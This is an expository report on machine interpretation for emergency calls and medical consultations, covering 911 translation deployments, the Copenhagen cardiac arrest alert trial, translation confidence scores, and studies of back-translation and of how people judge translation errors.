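Call-takers in Los Angeles used the telephone interpreting service in only 18 of the 61 calls. They may sometimes have been right not to use it. Tate describes a randomised trial that compared ways of giving chest compression instructions to people with limited English. Those who had a telephone interpreter understood the instructions better, but they started nearly two minutes later and their compressions were no better.

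This is the best argument for using software on emergency calls, since it can start translating without anyone dialing another number. But software also delays every message. LingualAI took 9.7 seconds per message, so five questions and five answers would involve 97 seconds of waiting, more than the minute Sanchez wanted to save. At two seconds per message, the total would be only 20 seconds. A human interpreter also needs time to repeat each sentence, so a fair comparison would measure the time from the start of the call to the ambulance's departure with each kind of interpreting.

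### What the deployments show

Presidio County, near the Mexican border, had been using software from the company Carbyne for about a month when Sanchez spoke to StateScoop. It translates calls live and shows the translation on the dispatcher's screen. Sanchez said that it had already shortened response times and was "very accurate", although "it may not spell correctly". Those are a supervisor's impressions, and the article gives no measurements. Spelling matters when the misspelt word is a street name, but Sanchez also said that dispatchers could match addresses and coordinates, which works even if the translation is wrong.

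New Orleans was already using live translation in October 2023, when Route Fifty's *AI-driven 911 translation saves first responders time, money* described the city's emergency call centre as one of the first to use it in both directions. Bringing in a human interpreter had sometimes delayed calls by up to a minute. Officials said the new service was up to 70% faster but did not explain how they had measured this. The software had trouble with the city's French and Creole street names, and Carbyne had a native speaker listen to callers and check the software's translations.

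Later statements make it unclear how far the city went with AI translation. In *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the US government agency NTIA, the centre's director describes two-way translation as a plan and says that staff still relied on human interpreters, using the software at the start of a call while they waited for one to join. In August 2026, the centre (OPCD) said in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* that it used AI only in "a very limited way", for car crashes. Taken literally, this would mean that it no longer used AI translation, but the centre was responding to a newspaper article about AI answering calls and may not have had translation in mind.

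The widest offer came in 2026 from DeskOfficer, a company founded in 2025. According to Government Technology's *911 Translate Offers (Mostly) Free Call Center Access*, it is offering its 911Translate software to all of the roughly 6,000 emergency call centres in the United States. The software covers more than 70 languages, and each centre gets 100 free minutes a month. The company's president said that people can die when an interpreter is delayed, and that the translations "sound like the native speaker of the language", which is a claim about fluency rather than accuracy. 911Translate's own page, *AI-Powered Language Translation*, lists a live transcript and an "escalation option" among the features.

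There appears to be no published independent study of how accurately software interprets real emergency calls. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases up to August 2026 and found 18 studies of AI in emergency medical call-taking. They describe none of them as a test of live interpretation, but their review excluded conference papers and preprints, so it could have missed one. Centres are therefore buying software based on companies' claims and colleagues' impressions, although CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says in *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) that such tools need significant evaluation.

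### An independent look at emergency texts

Some evidence comes from a related service that translates text messages sent to 911. For *LLMs in the Real World*, Court, Downing and Elsner (2026) visited a centre in Ohio whose service advertised 55 languages. The supplier had given staff no data on the service's accuracy, and no human translator checked the messages, either live or afterwards. The supplier's representative said the service was meant to speed up responses, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

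Two visitors tried the service in their native languages, and both ran into problems. For Arabic, the software was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety that people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking tester could not find all the characters he needed on a Devanagari keyboard. A test on well-edited Arabic and Nepali sentences would not have revealed either problem.

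The call-taker sees the original message and its translation, but usually cannot read the original. The person texting is not told that software is translating, and sees neither the English translation nor which language the software detected. Court and colleagues recommend showing the translation to both sides, because someone texting in Arabic is more likely to know some English than the call-taker is to know Arabic. The person texting could then check the translation without making anyone wait, though someone hiding from an attacker may not stop to read it.

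The service was meant for people who could not safely speak on the phone, but one local news report presented it as a replacement for interpreters. Staff at the centre told Court and colleagues that they always prefer a voice call, because they also learn from background sounds and distress in the caller's voice. The centre already had human interpreters for voice calls and used them in about 4,000 of 670,000 calls (0.6%) in 2024. An estimated 6.4% of residents over the age of five speak English less than very well. Some of them can manage a call in English and others may avoid calling, so the difference between these percentages does not show how many callers went without help they needed.

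### Noise, panic and scripted questions

Emergency calls are difficult for speech recognisers because callers shout, cry or whisper, often with traffic or other people in the background. Emergency-call nurses interviewed in *The perspectives of Swedish registered nurses about managing difficult calls* mentioned bad connections, background noise and callers who spoke little Swedish. LanguageLine, which sells human interpreting, says current AI often struggles with the "acoustic chaos" of a 911 call. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but some measurements support the claim.

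A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Lee and colleagues report a study of simulated French emergency calls in which OpenAI's Whisper had a word error rate of 35.8%. The best recogniser, which the researchers had trained further on similar calls, had a rate of 16.1%. In another study, apparently using real calls, the best of three recognisers had a rate of 42.1%. Newer recognisers probably do better, and many of the errors may be harmless, but the rest would carry over into the translation.

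The call-taker also cannot see the caller, whereas a doctor might notice a patient's puzzled expression or watch where the patient points. Software that passes on only the translated words would remove the caller's voice too. The New Orleans system also let the dispatcher hear the caller's original audio, so the dispatcher could at least notice panic or a child crying.

In other ways, calls are easier to interpret than consultations. Call-takers ask mostly the same questions, and many of the answers are a number, a yes or a no. Professional translators could therefore translate and record the standard questions and the instructions for chest compressions in advance. Someone could check those recordings weeks before a call, and the software would then translate only the answers and any unscripted questions live.

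The script can also make a large difference. Between the two periods that Sanko and colleagues studied, Los Angeles adopted a new script that had fewer questions and required call-takers to treat a vague answer about breathing as a sign of cardiac arrest, so that a misunderstanding would lead to too much help instead of too little. Among callers with limited English, the number who gave chest compressions with the call-taker's help rose from 7 of 26 to 22 of 35, while the use of interpreters hardly changed. Survival did not measurably improve, and this was a small before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that simpler questions can overcome part of the language barrier without translation.

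A phone's location can also help dispatchers check a translated address. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* describes how mobile phones in Copenhagen automatically send their location to the emergency centre. The dispatcher still asks the caller for the location, which gives two independent answers to compare. If the translated street name is on the other side of the city from the phone, the dispatcher knows that something is wrong, even without understanding the caller's language.

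### The cardiac arrest alarm in Copenhagen

A program that warned call-takers of likely mistakes during the call would seem useful. The closest controlled evidence on how call-takers respond to live AI warnings comes from Copenhagen, where the warnings concerned cardiac arrest instead of translation. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that recalculated, every second of an emergency call, the probability that the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the probability exceeded a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

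Between September 2018 and December 2019, the researchers randomly split 5,242 calls that the program had flagged into two groups. In one group, the dispatcher saw the alert; in the other, the program recorded it but did not show it. The researchers excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, then compared the two groups using the remaining 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

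| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Showing the alert barely changed how quickly dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after the alert appeared on the screen, compared with 22 seconds after the program recorded the alert when it was hidden.

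Yet the program was better than the dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests. Across all 169,049 calls that it processed, it detected 85.0% of them, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its weakness was false alarms. It wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls, but there were so many of these that most alerts were false. Of the 1,110 calls about a cardiac arrest, the program flagged about 940, and of the remaining 167,939 it flagged about 4,370. The share of alerts that were correct was therefore

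940 / (940 + 4,370) ≈ 0.18

or 18%. A dispatcher who has seen four false alarms for every real one has good reason to keep asking questions. The alert also gave no reasons for its warning, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher had no quick way to tell a good alert from a bad one. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

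Obeying every alert might still have been worthwhile. The researchers calculated that it would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many ambulances the city has to spare, which is hard for a dispatcher to judge during a call.

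The trial also had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect an improvement of about ten percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the cardiac arrests. The trial included only cases that the program had flagged, and these were evidently easier for people to recognise too. A rough confidence interval calculated from the published counts runs from two points worse to seven points better with the alert, so it may have helped a little. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, and may have learned from the alerts they saw. Even so, a program that was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers had no clear effect on what they did.

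### Later trials and the program's blind spots

Lee and colleagues found only one other randomised trial, in which Spangler and colleagues gave staff computer-generated risk assessments to help them decide which patients should get an ambulance first when there were not enough ambulances. Staff prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases with the assessments and 62.5% without them. The result was barely statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues rated the trial as having a high risk of bias. If the effect is real, one reason may be that the assessments helped staff with a decision they already had to make, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation to suggest a different decision.

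A Swedish study of another cardiac arrest detector, also covered in the review, found that the detector recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. The earlier alert helps the patient only if the dispatcher acts on it, and the Copenhagen dispatchers mostly carried on as before.

In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) re-examined the Copenhagen calls to study the program's mistakes. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the cardiac arrests the program missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who said the patient was breathing normally, or a language barrier. A dispatcher who took the absence of an alert as reassurance could therefore be misled on the calls where the caller was hardest to understand.

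## Can a confidence signal tell people when to distrust the output?

A confidence signal warns the doctor about the translation itself, whereas the Copenhagen program warned dispatchers about what a caller was describing. A program can compute the signal much faster than a bilingual person could compare the translation with the original, so it might arrive before the patient acts. It is useful only if the low scores fall on the dangerous sentences and a doctor can act on them in the middle of a conversation.

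### Where the score comes from

The simplest confidence signal comes from the translation model itself. It builds a sentence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. A low probability for the chosen token can indicate an error, but it can also mean only that several good translations were available. For example, two correct words for "tablet" might each get 45%. The model can also give a high probability to a wrong word. Another approach is to ask a large language model to state how confident it is in each word.

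Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*) tested both approaches on translations from English into five languages. Human annotators had marked the errors in these translations. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.02 and 0.23, only slightly better than random guessing. The two models were already about two years old, so newer ones may be better at detecting their own mistakes.

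Quality estimation uses a second model to predict how people would rate a translation. Developers train it on translations that people have already rated, and it needs only the original and the translation, not a correct human translation for comparison. One such model, COMET-QE, gives a score between −1 and 1, with positive scores meaning better than average. The score is not the probability that the sentence is right, and the ratings behind it reflect general quality, not danger to a patient. These models can also need a lot of computation. In *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025) built one that needs less, estimates the uncertainty of its own score and can stop partway through the calculation, which might suit live use.

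### Calibration and thresholds

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the output is right: of the outputs scored 90%, nine in ten are right. To measure this, researchers sort outputs into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its actual accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

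Here *n*ᵢ is the number of outputs in group *i*, *N* is the total number, *a*ᵢ is the share of the group that is right and *s*ᵢ is its average score. Suppose software scores 80 utterances at 95% and 76 of them are right. The share that is right matches the score, so the gap is zero. It scores another 20 at 70%, but only 10 are right, a gap of 20 points. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

A calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. If 98% of utterances are right and the software scores every one 98%, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the doctor can't tell which utterances are wrong. Marashian and colleagues found a similar problem with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens. Entropy was the best-calibrated signal, with an average ECE of 0.05 for one model and 0.06 for the other, but its average F1 score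 for finding errors was only 0.13.

To turn a confidence score into a warning, someone has to choose a threshold. Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, chose theirs using 480 recorded utterances from a pilot study. They flagged any utterance that the speech recogniser scored below 0.93 for confidence. This caught 85% of the utterances with errors, but it also flagged 25% of the correct ones. A lower threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

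### Scoring speech

Most quality estimation models compare a source text with its translation, so they can miss errors made when speech is transcribed. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the transcript and the translation still agree, which gives the estimator no basis for a low score. It would need the audio to detect the mistake.

There is still no established way to evaluate quality estimation for speech, according to Macháček, Züfle and Klejch's *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026). They made a small test from 32 minutes of recorded talks and debate, translated between English and Czech, German or Hebrew. Volunteers marked the errors, about half of which came from speech recognition. XCOMET, a text-based estimator working from automatic transcripts, found 41% of the wrong text, but only 17% of the text it flagged was wrong.

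Human annotators are not a perfect standard either. When two of the volunteers marked the same translations again a month later, their new marks matched their old ones with F1 scores of 72% for Czech and 56% for German. XCOMET scored roughly half as high on those languages, at 39% and 31%, and found almost nothing on Hebrew. A model with access to the audio was slightly better at finding speech recognition errors, while XCOMET was slightly better at finding errors from translation alone, so a good signal may need both.

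*HydraQE* (2026) also favours using the audio, reporting that a model that scores speech directly can outperform one that relies on a transcript. But a good estimator may not fit on a small device. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) describes a translator that uses a quality score to decide what to do with its own output. Stronger estimators would probably separate good translations from bad ones more reliably, but they need more memory than the device has. Its developers also did not measure how it performs on spontaneous or noisy speech, which it would encounter in a clinic.

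### Sixty-five physicians and 28 sentences

Even an accurate score helps only if it changes what people decide. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*. They took 28 sentences from six sets of emergency department discharge instructions in San Francisco and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the original meaning and rated its clinical risk from insignificant to life-threatening.

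The participants were 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They first saw each sentence and its translation without help, decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. Then they judged the same sentences again, 30 of them with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation into English. The researchers told them all to disregard lawsuits and to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient, which may have made them more lenient.

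COMET-QE scores determined the labels. Translations that scored above 0.101 were labeled as having a meaning "consistent with the source", those between 0.072 and 0.101 as retaining most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as preserving only some of it and missing significant parts. The researchers set these thresholds using 125 sentences that a bilingual physician had checked. Ten of the 28 sentences fell into the middle band, which covers only 0.029 points on a scale two points wide, so a tiny change in score could change the label.

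To measure the physicians' decisions, Mehandru and colleagues used confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

CWA = (1/*S*) Σ (±*c*/5)

*S* is the number of sentences and *c* is the physician's confidence in each decision. The sign is positive if the decision was correct and negative otherwise. A decision was correct if the physician gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one. In the paper's results, scores are multiplied by 100, so a correct decision with full confidence scores 100, a wrong one with full confidence scores −100, and a wrong one with the lowest confidence scores −20.

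The quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, the average went from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not a statistically significant change. Since both groups saw the sentences twice, practice alone probably does not explain the improvement with labels. But 19.6 is a low score. A physician who always reported a confidence of 3 would get 19.6 by deciding correctly about 66% of the time, and 11.2 by deciding correctly about 59% of the time.

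The results looked very different for the most dangerous translations. These are the sentences for which the paper gives separate results:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with a quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two seizure medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
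| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| You fainted because of a vasovagal response | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Do not drink or drive while taking a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, similar painkillers and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Physicians who saw back-translations caught far more of the harmful errors, but their overall average did not improve, because confidence-weighted accuracy gives a life-threatening mistake no more weight than a harmless one. They did better on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones because they withheld more translations of both kinds. Withholding too much is the safer mistake when an interpreter is available, but it is a serious one if the patient then leaves with no instructions.

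In the published counts, the life-threatening translation got the lowest label, and a fifth of the physicians who saw it would still have given it to the patient. Both high-risk translations got the middle label. Physicians apparently read "most of the meaning" as good enough, although the missing part can be how to take an antibiotic. Different wording might have led to better decisions from the same scores.

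Afterwards, physicians who had used quality estimation rated their confidence in using it in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, while those who had seen back-translations rated their confidence in using Google Translate at 1.6. Confidence was therefore higher in the group whose system had helped less with harmful errors. Perhaps garbled back-translations had made the other group more wary, which would have been reasonable.

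### How many warnings would be right?

We can use the same experiment to estimate how often a warning would be a false alarm, counting a translation as harmful if the bilingual physicians rated its risk as moderate or worse.

| COMET-QE label | Harmful translations | Other translations |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 2 | 12 |
| Most of the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 19 |

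If every label below "consistent" counts as a warning, the signal flags seven of the nine harmful translations (78%) and seven of the 19 others (37%). That might seem a tolerable trade, but harmful translations made up a third of this sample and would be much rarer in a real conversation. The share of warnings that are right depends on how rare they are:

share right = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

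Here *p* is the share of utterances that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful utterances the signal flags, and *f* is the share of other utterances it flags. If four of 200 utterances (2%) carry a harmful error, the signal would flag about three of the four and about 72 of the other 196. Only about 4% of the warnings would be right, compared with 18% in Copenhagen.

Limiting warnings to the lowest confidence label would not help. The signal would flag about 21 harmless utterances instead of 72, but it would catch only about one harmful utterance instead of three. At either setting, about 4% of flagged utterances would be harmful, compared with 2% of all utterances. A perfectly calibrated display would therefore have to describe a flagged utterance as 96% likely to be harmless, which most doctors would find reassuring.

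These figures are rough because they rest on nine harmful sentences, and the researchers deliberately chose sentences that were complex or contained words with several meanings. "Does this hurt?" would probably set off fewer false alarms than a sentence about seizure medicines. If the signal flagged only 10% of harmless utterances, about 14% of its warnings would be right. The share would also rise if errors were more common. In an earlier review of discharge instructions that Mehandru and colleagues cite, 2% of the sentences in Spanish and 8% of those in Chinese risked clinically significant harm. At 8%, with the original false-alarm rate, about 15% of warnings would be right, so most warnings would be false in either case.

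### How people judge fluent mistakes

A poor signal might still be better than people's unaided judgement. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested that judgement on 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. To help a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost, the visitors read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, and for each chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. The second and third translations contained errors. One translated the Spanish for "I stepped on letters and signs of many languages" as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The right picture showed a floor covered with letters, and the wrong one showed notes with words written by visitors.

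Visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes of meaning. Those with none missed even the awkward English, although other English speakers had spotted it. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, visitors with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often, but the type of error had no significant effect on their confidence.

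Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations mainly because they had no way to judge them, not because they were sure the translations were right. That is a good argument for a confidence signal, because telling a doctor that software makes mistakes does little if the doctor already suspects this and cannot tell where the mistakes are. Marine Carpuat, who worked on both this study and the one with physicians, said in TRAILS's *Evaluating Machine Translation Systems in Emergency Rooms* that the strategies people develop on their own can be misleading, but AI feedback can help them calibrate their trust.

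There is some evidence that people use good information about quality. When the English speakers in the study by Attanasio and colleagues learned how well a Portuguese speaker had understood their translated requests, their ratings fell and became more spread out. The standard deviation rose from about 0.9 to 1.2 points in all three language groups, which suggests they had begun to distinguish good translations from bad ones. But that information came from people who had read and checked the translations. An automatic score that is often wrong could spread the ratings just as widely without making them more accurate.

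### Using a signal during a conversation

The physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment could study each label for as long as they liked, but a doctor using live interpretation is watching the patient and thinking about the next question. A coloured bar on the phone helps only if she looks at it, and checking it for every sentence means repeatedly looking away from the patient.

The signal could be audible instead. Nowrin and Vertanen had 48 people read short phrases aloud, then listen to a synthetic voice reading back what the recogniser had heard and decide whether it matched. They were right 80% of the time at normal speed, 85% when the voice slowed down for phrases in which the recogniser had low confidence, and 79% when a beep came before those phrases. Neither result differed significantly from the one at normal speed. Slowing the uncertain phrases added only 7% to the time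 per phrase, while the beep added 20%.

This task was easier than checking a translation, because the listeners knew exactly what they had said and heard it back in their own language. They still located only about half of the recognition errors, and only 2% of the errors in which the recogniser had added a word. Yet 94% of the listeners agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed. A patient who hears the voice slow down in Burmese would not know what the doctor had said in English, and might take the slower voice for emphasis.

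A confidence score can also come too late. To score a whole sentence, the estimator needs the whole translation, and software that starts speaking early has already played part of it by then. A developer could hold back the audio until the score was ready, but that would lengthen the delay. Otherwise the warning arrives after the patient has heard the sentence, and someone has to retract what was said.

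The usefulness of a warning also depends on who sees it. The doctor knows what she meant and can rephrase it, but she cannot tell from a score for the whole sentence which part went wrong. She might simplify the description of the symptoms when the problem was the name of the drug. In Mehandru and colleagues' survey, physicians most wanted to be told plainly whether the translation was correct, where each error was, and what medical type of error it was. The patient could ask the doctor to repeat the sentence if the app explained the warning in the patient's language. When the patient is speaking, the doctor receives the translation and can ask again, but an anxious patient may take a repeated question to mean that the first answer was wrong.

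All of these responses take time. If 75 of 200 utterances produced a warning, and the doctor rephrased each of those utterances and waited ten seconds for the new translation, the consultation would take over 12 minutes longer. Few clinics could spare that much time, so doctors would probably start ignoring most of the warnings, including the three that mattered. The clinic could also pass uncertain sentences to a human interpreter, but a signal that flags more than a third of the conversation would save the interpreter almost no time.

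The doctor may take the absence of a warning as assurance. On the same figures, about 125 of the 200 utterances would pass without a warning, and on average about one of them would contain a harmful error. The risk per unflagged utterance is therefore 0.7%, down from 2% overall. This lower risk does not justify skipping other precautions, such as asking the patient to repeat the plan. An explicit "consistent" label may be riskier than no warning, because it reads like a guarantee. In the experiment, the bilingual physicians judged four of the 14 sentences with this label to be inadequate. Mehandru and colleagues also cite a study of travel bookings in which feedback on translation quality could make people more confident without improving their results.

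### Would better scores solve the problem?

COMET-QE dates from 2021 and was not designed to detect harm. A better-calibrated score, or one trained specifically on dangerous errors, might produce far fewer false alarms. By the formula above, if 2% of utterances are harmful and a signal still catches 78% of them, it could flag no more than about 1.6% of harmless utterances for half of its warnings to be right, whereas COMET-QE flagged 37% of them in the experiment.

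Some detectors have come close to this on written text. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) trained language models to detect critical errors, such as a reversed meaning or a distorted fact, in German translations of English sentences. On one large dataset, where 5.5% of the translations had such errors, the best model detected them with an F1 score of 0.91. If it missed as many errors as it raised false alarms, a detector that good would be right in about three-quarters of its warnings even when only 2% of utterances were harmful.

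But the errors in that dataset were relatively obvious, and the model had trained on examples from the same collection. The best F1 score was 0.65 on another dataset with subtler changes of meaning, the kind of error that most needs a warning in a clinic.

The strongest current result comes from *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026). Its best system combines error reports from three large language models and uses one of the models to reconcile the differences. On 600 translations from English into Russian, it found 82% of the major errors that professional linguists had marked. Of the passages it marked as major errors, the linguists had also marked 71% as major. Both figures were 65% when one linguist was compared with the others in the same way, so on this task the system found major errors at least as well as the experts did.

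That is a large improvement on COMET-QE, but it is not yet a reliable warning. The 82% includes major errors that the system found but rated as minor, which a warning shown only for major errors would miss. Popov and colleagues note that both experts and models often underrate serious errors, and that automatic gating would need further work on severity. The system's precision (the share of flagged passages that annotators had also marked, whatever their severity) was 46% for Russian but only about 10% for translations from English into Italian or Chinese. The researchers attribute the low figures to annotators marking far fewer errors in those datasets. A second human annotator also had low precision there, at about 20%, so the low figures are partly due to the test.

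The system costs about 17 cents per passage, compared with 0.2 to 3.9 cents for a single model, but it is still much cheaper than an expert. In a clinic, the delay may matter more than the cost, because the reconciling model cannot start until the other reports are ready. The test used written translations, so it did not show whether the system would detect errors in recognising the doctor's speech.

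The most relevant clinical test is less encouraging. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) translated 310 German radiology reports into English with DeepL, a commercial translation program. Radiologists who rated and corrected the translations found most of them good or excellent, but one had turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, a term for increased hardening of tissue, into "multiple sclerosis", a different disease. The sentence would look normal to a doctor who could not read the German.

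Eight radiologists reviewed 30 of the reports, and the researchers tested whether automatic scores could identify the ones that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad report gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for random scores. The automatic methods, including COMET-QE and two large language models (Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1), had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.65, and none was significantly better than chance. When a report counted as bad only if at least two radiologists had rated it poor or unusable, the two language models reached 0.77 and 0.79. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 30 reports, and neither language model is a leading one any longer.

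The score is hard to calibrate partly because the radiologists hardly agreed on which translations were bad. Krippendorff's alpha for their ratings was 0.078, barely above chance. They agreed much more closely on which words to change, so Seibold and colleagues trained a model to predict which phrases the radiologists would edit, using their corrections and artificial errors such as changed numbers, swapped left and right, and missing negations. For phrases that at least six of the eight radiologists had changed, the model reached an AUC of 0.73.

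Highlighting a doubtful phrase would help a doctor more than a score for the whole sentence, since she could repeat just the dose or the name of the drug. But an AUC of 0.73 would still produce many false alarms, and the researchers describe the model as a way to direct a human reviewer's attention, not as a safety filter. They have not yet tested whether the highlights save reviewers time or help them catch more errors. Unlike the doctor and patient, their reviewers could read both languages and had the whole report in front of them.

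## Does translating the output back catch dangerous errors?

A doctor who sees a low confidence score knows that something may be wrong, but not what. Back-translation gives her a sentence in her own language that she can compare with what she said. Sometimes the comparison reveals the error. If the trooper in the Kansas car search had translated his Spanish question back, he would have read "Can I find the car?" But the software has to translate twice to produce that sentence, and either translation can be wrong.

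### One sentence, four outcomes

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to stop taking some tablets for a few days and says, "Hold the tablets until Friday." In an American hospital "hold" often means "don't take", and it is the same word that Google Translate once turned into an instruction to keep taking a kidney medicine. The software translates her sentence into Spanish for the patient, then translates the Spanish back into English for her to read. These invented examples show what can happen:

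| Spanish that the patient hears | What the patient understands | English that the doctor reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *No tome las pastillas hasta el viernes* | Don't take the tablets until Friday | Don't take the tablets until Friday | Both translations are right |
| *Siga tomando las pastillas hasta el viernes* | Keep taking the tablets until Friday | Keep taking the tablets until Friday | The doctor can see the error |
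| *Mantenga las pastillas hasta el viernes* | Probably, keep on with the tablets until Friday | Hold the tablets until Friday | The error is hidden |
| *Suspenda las pastillas hasta el viernes* | Stop the tablets until Friday | Hang the tablets until Friday | False alarm |

The third row contains the dangerous error. *Mantener* means to keep or maintain, but it can also be translated as "hold", so the return translation gives the doctor her original word. She reads it in the sense she intended and sees a match, although the patient has understood the opposite. In the fourth row the Spanish is fine, but *suspender* can also mean "hang", and the return translation uses that sense by mistake.

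Mehandru and colleagues report that critics of back-translation have pointed out both faults since at least 2005. Feinberg and colleagues used back-translation to measure errors in their study, but professional translators did it, and a clinic with a translator in the room would not need the check.

Let *m* be the chance that the return translation hides an error, and *n* the chance that the doctor notices an error that is visible. The chance that she catches an error is then

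(1 − *m*) × *n*

Suppose, for illustration, that the return translation hides 20% of errors (*m* = 0.2) and she notices 80% of the rest (*n* = 0.8). She then catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64% of all errors. Even if she noticed every visible error, she would catch only 80%.

The value of *m* is an average over many different errors. If translating the output back doesn't reveal the error in "Hold the tablets", it probably won't reveal it when the doctor repeats the sentence either. She would do better to rephrase it as "Do not take the tablets", but she has no reason to when the back-translation matches her original words perfectly.

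### Would you share this translation?

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested how well people make this comparison. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and asked them to imagine passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it. Five bilingual annotators had already judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe.

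Participants first decided without help, then again with one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw suspected errors highlighted in the Spanish text. Another read a language model's short assessment of the translation, and a third read a back-translation by Google Translate. The fourth saw a table of questions about the English sentence, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation. Each group had 18 people after the researchers excluded one person who had failed the attention checks.

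| Feedback | Right decisions before feedback | Right decisions after feedback | After feedback, safe translations | After feedback, unsafe translations | Right decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
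| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Every kind of feedback except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. People given the question-and-answer tables had the highest final score, but they had also done best without help. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

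The paper calls the last column "over-reliance", but it includes people who first accepted a safe translation and then rejected it, which is closer to under-reliance. This matters most for the model's explanations. They turned 48 decisions from right to wrong, and 31 of those were rejections of safe translations, so the explanations made people too cautious more often than too trusting.

Participants were generally better at confirming safe translations than at catching unsafe ones. The back-translation group rejected half of the unsafe translations before seeing any feedback, about what chance would produce, and 62% after seeing the back-translation. The 62% is close to the 64% in the illustration above, but it includes translations that participants had already rejected. A better measure is how often people who were about to share an unsafe translation changed their minds after seeing the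 back-translation, which happened in 37 of 89 cases (42%). In another 16 cases, someone who had rejected an unsafe translation then decided to share it.

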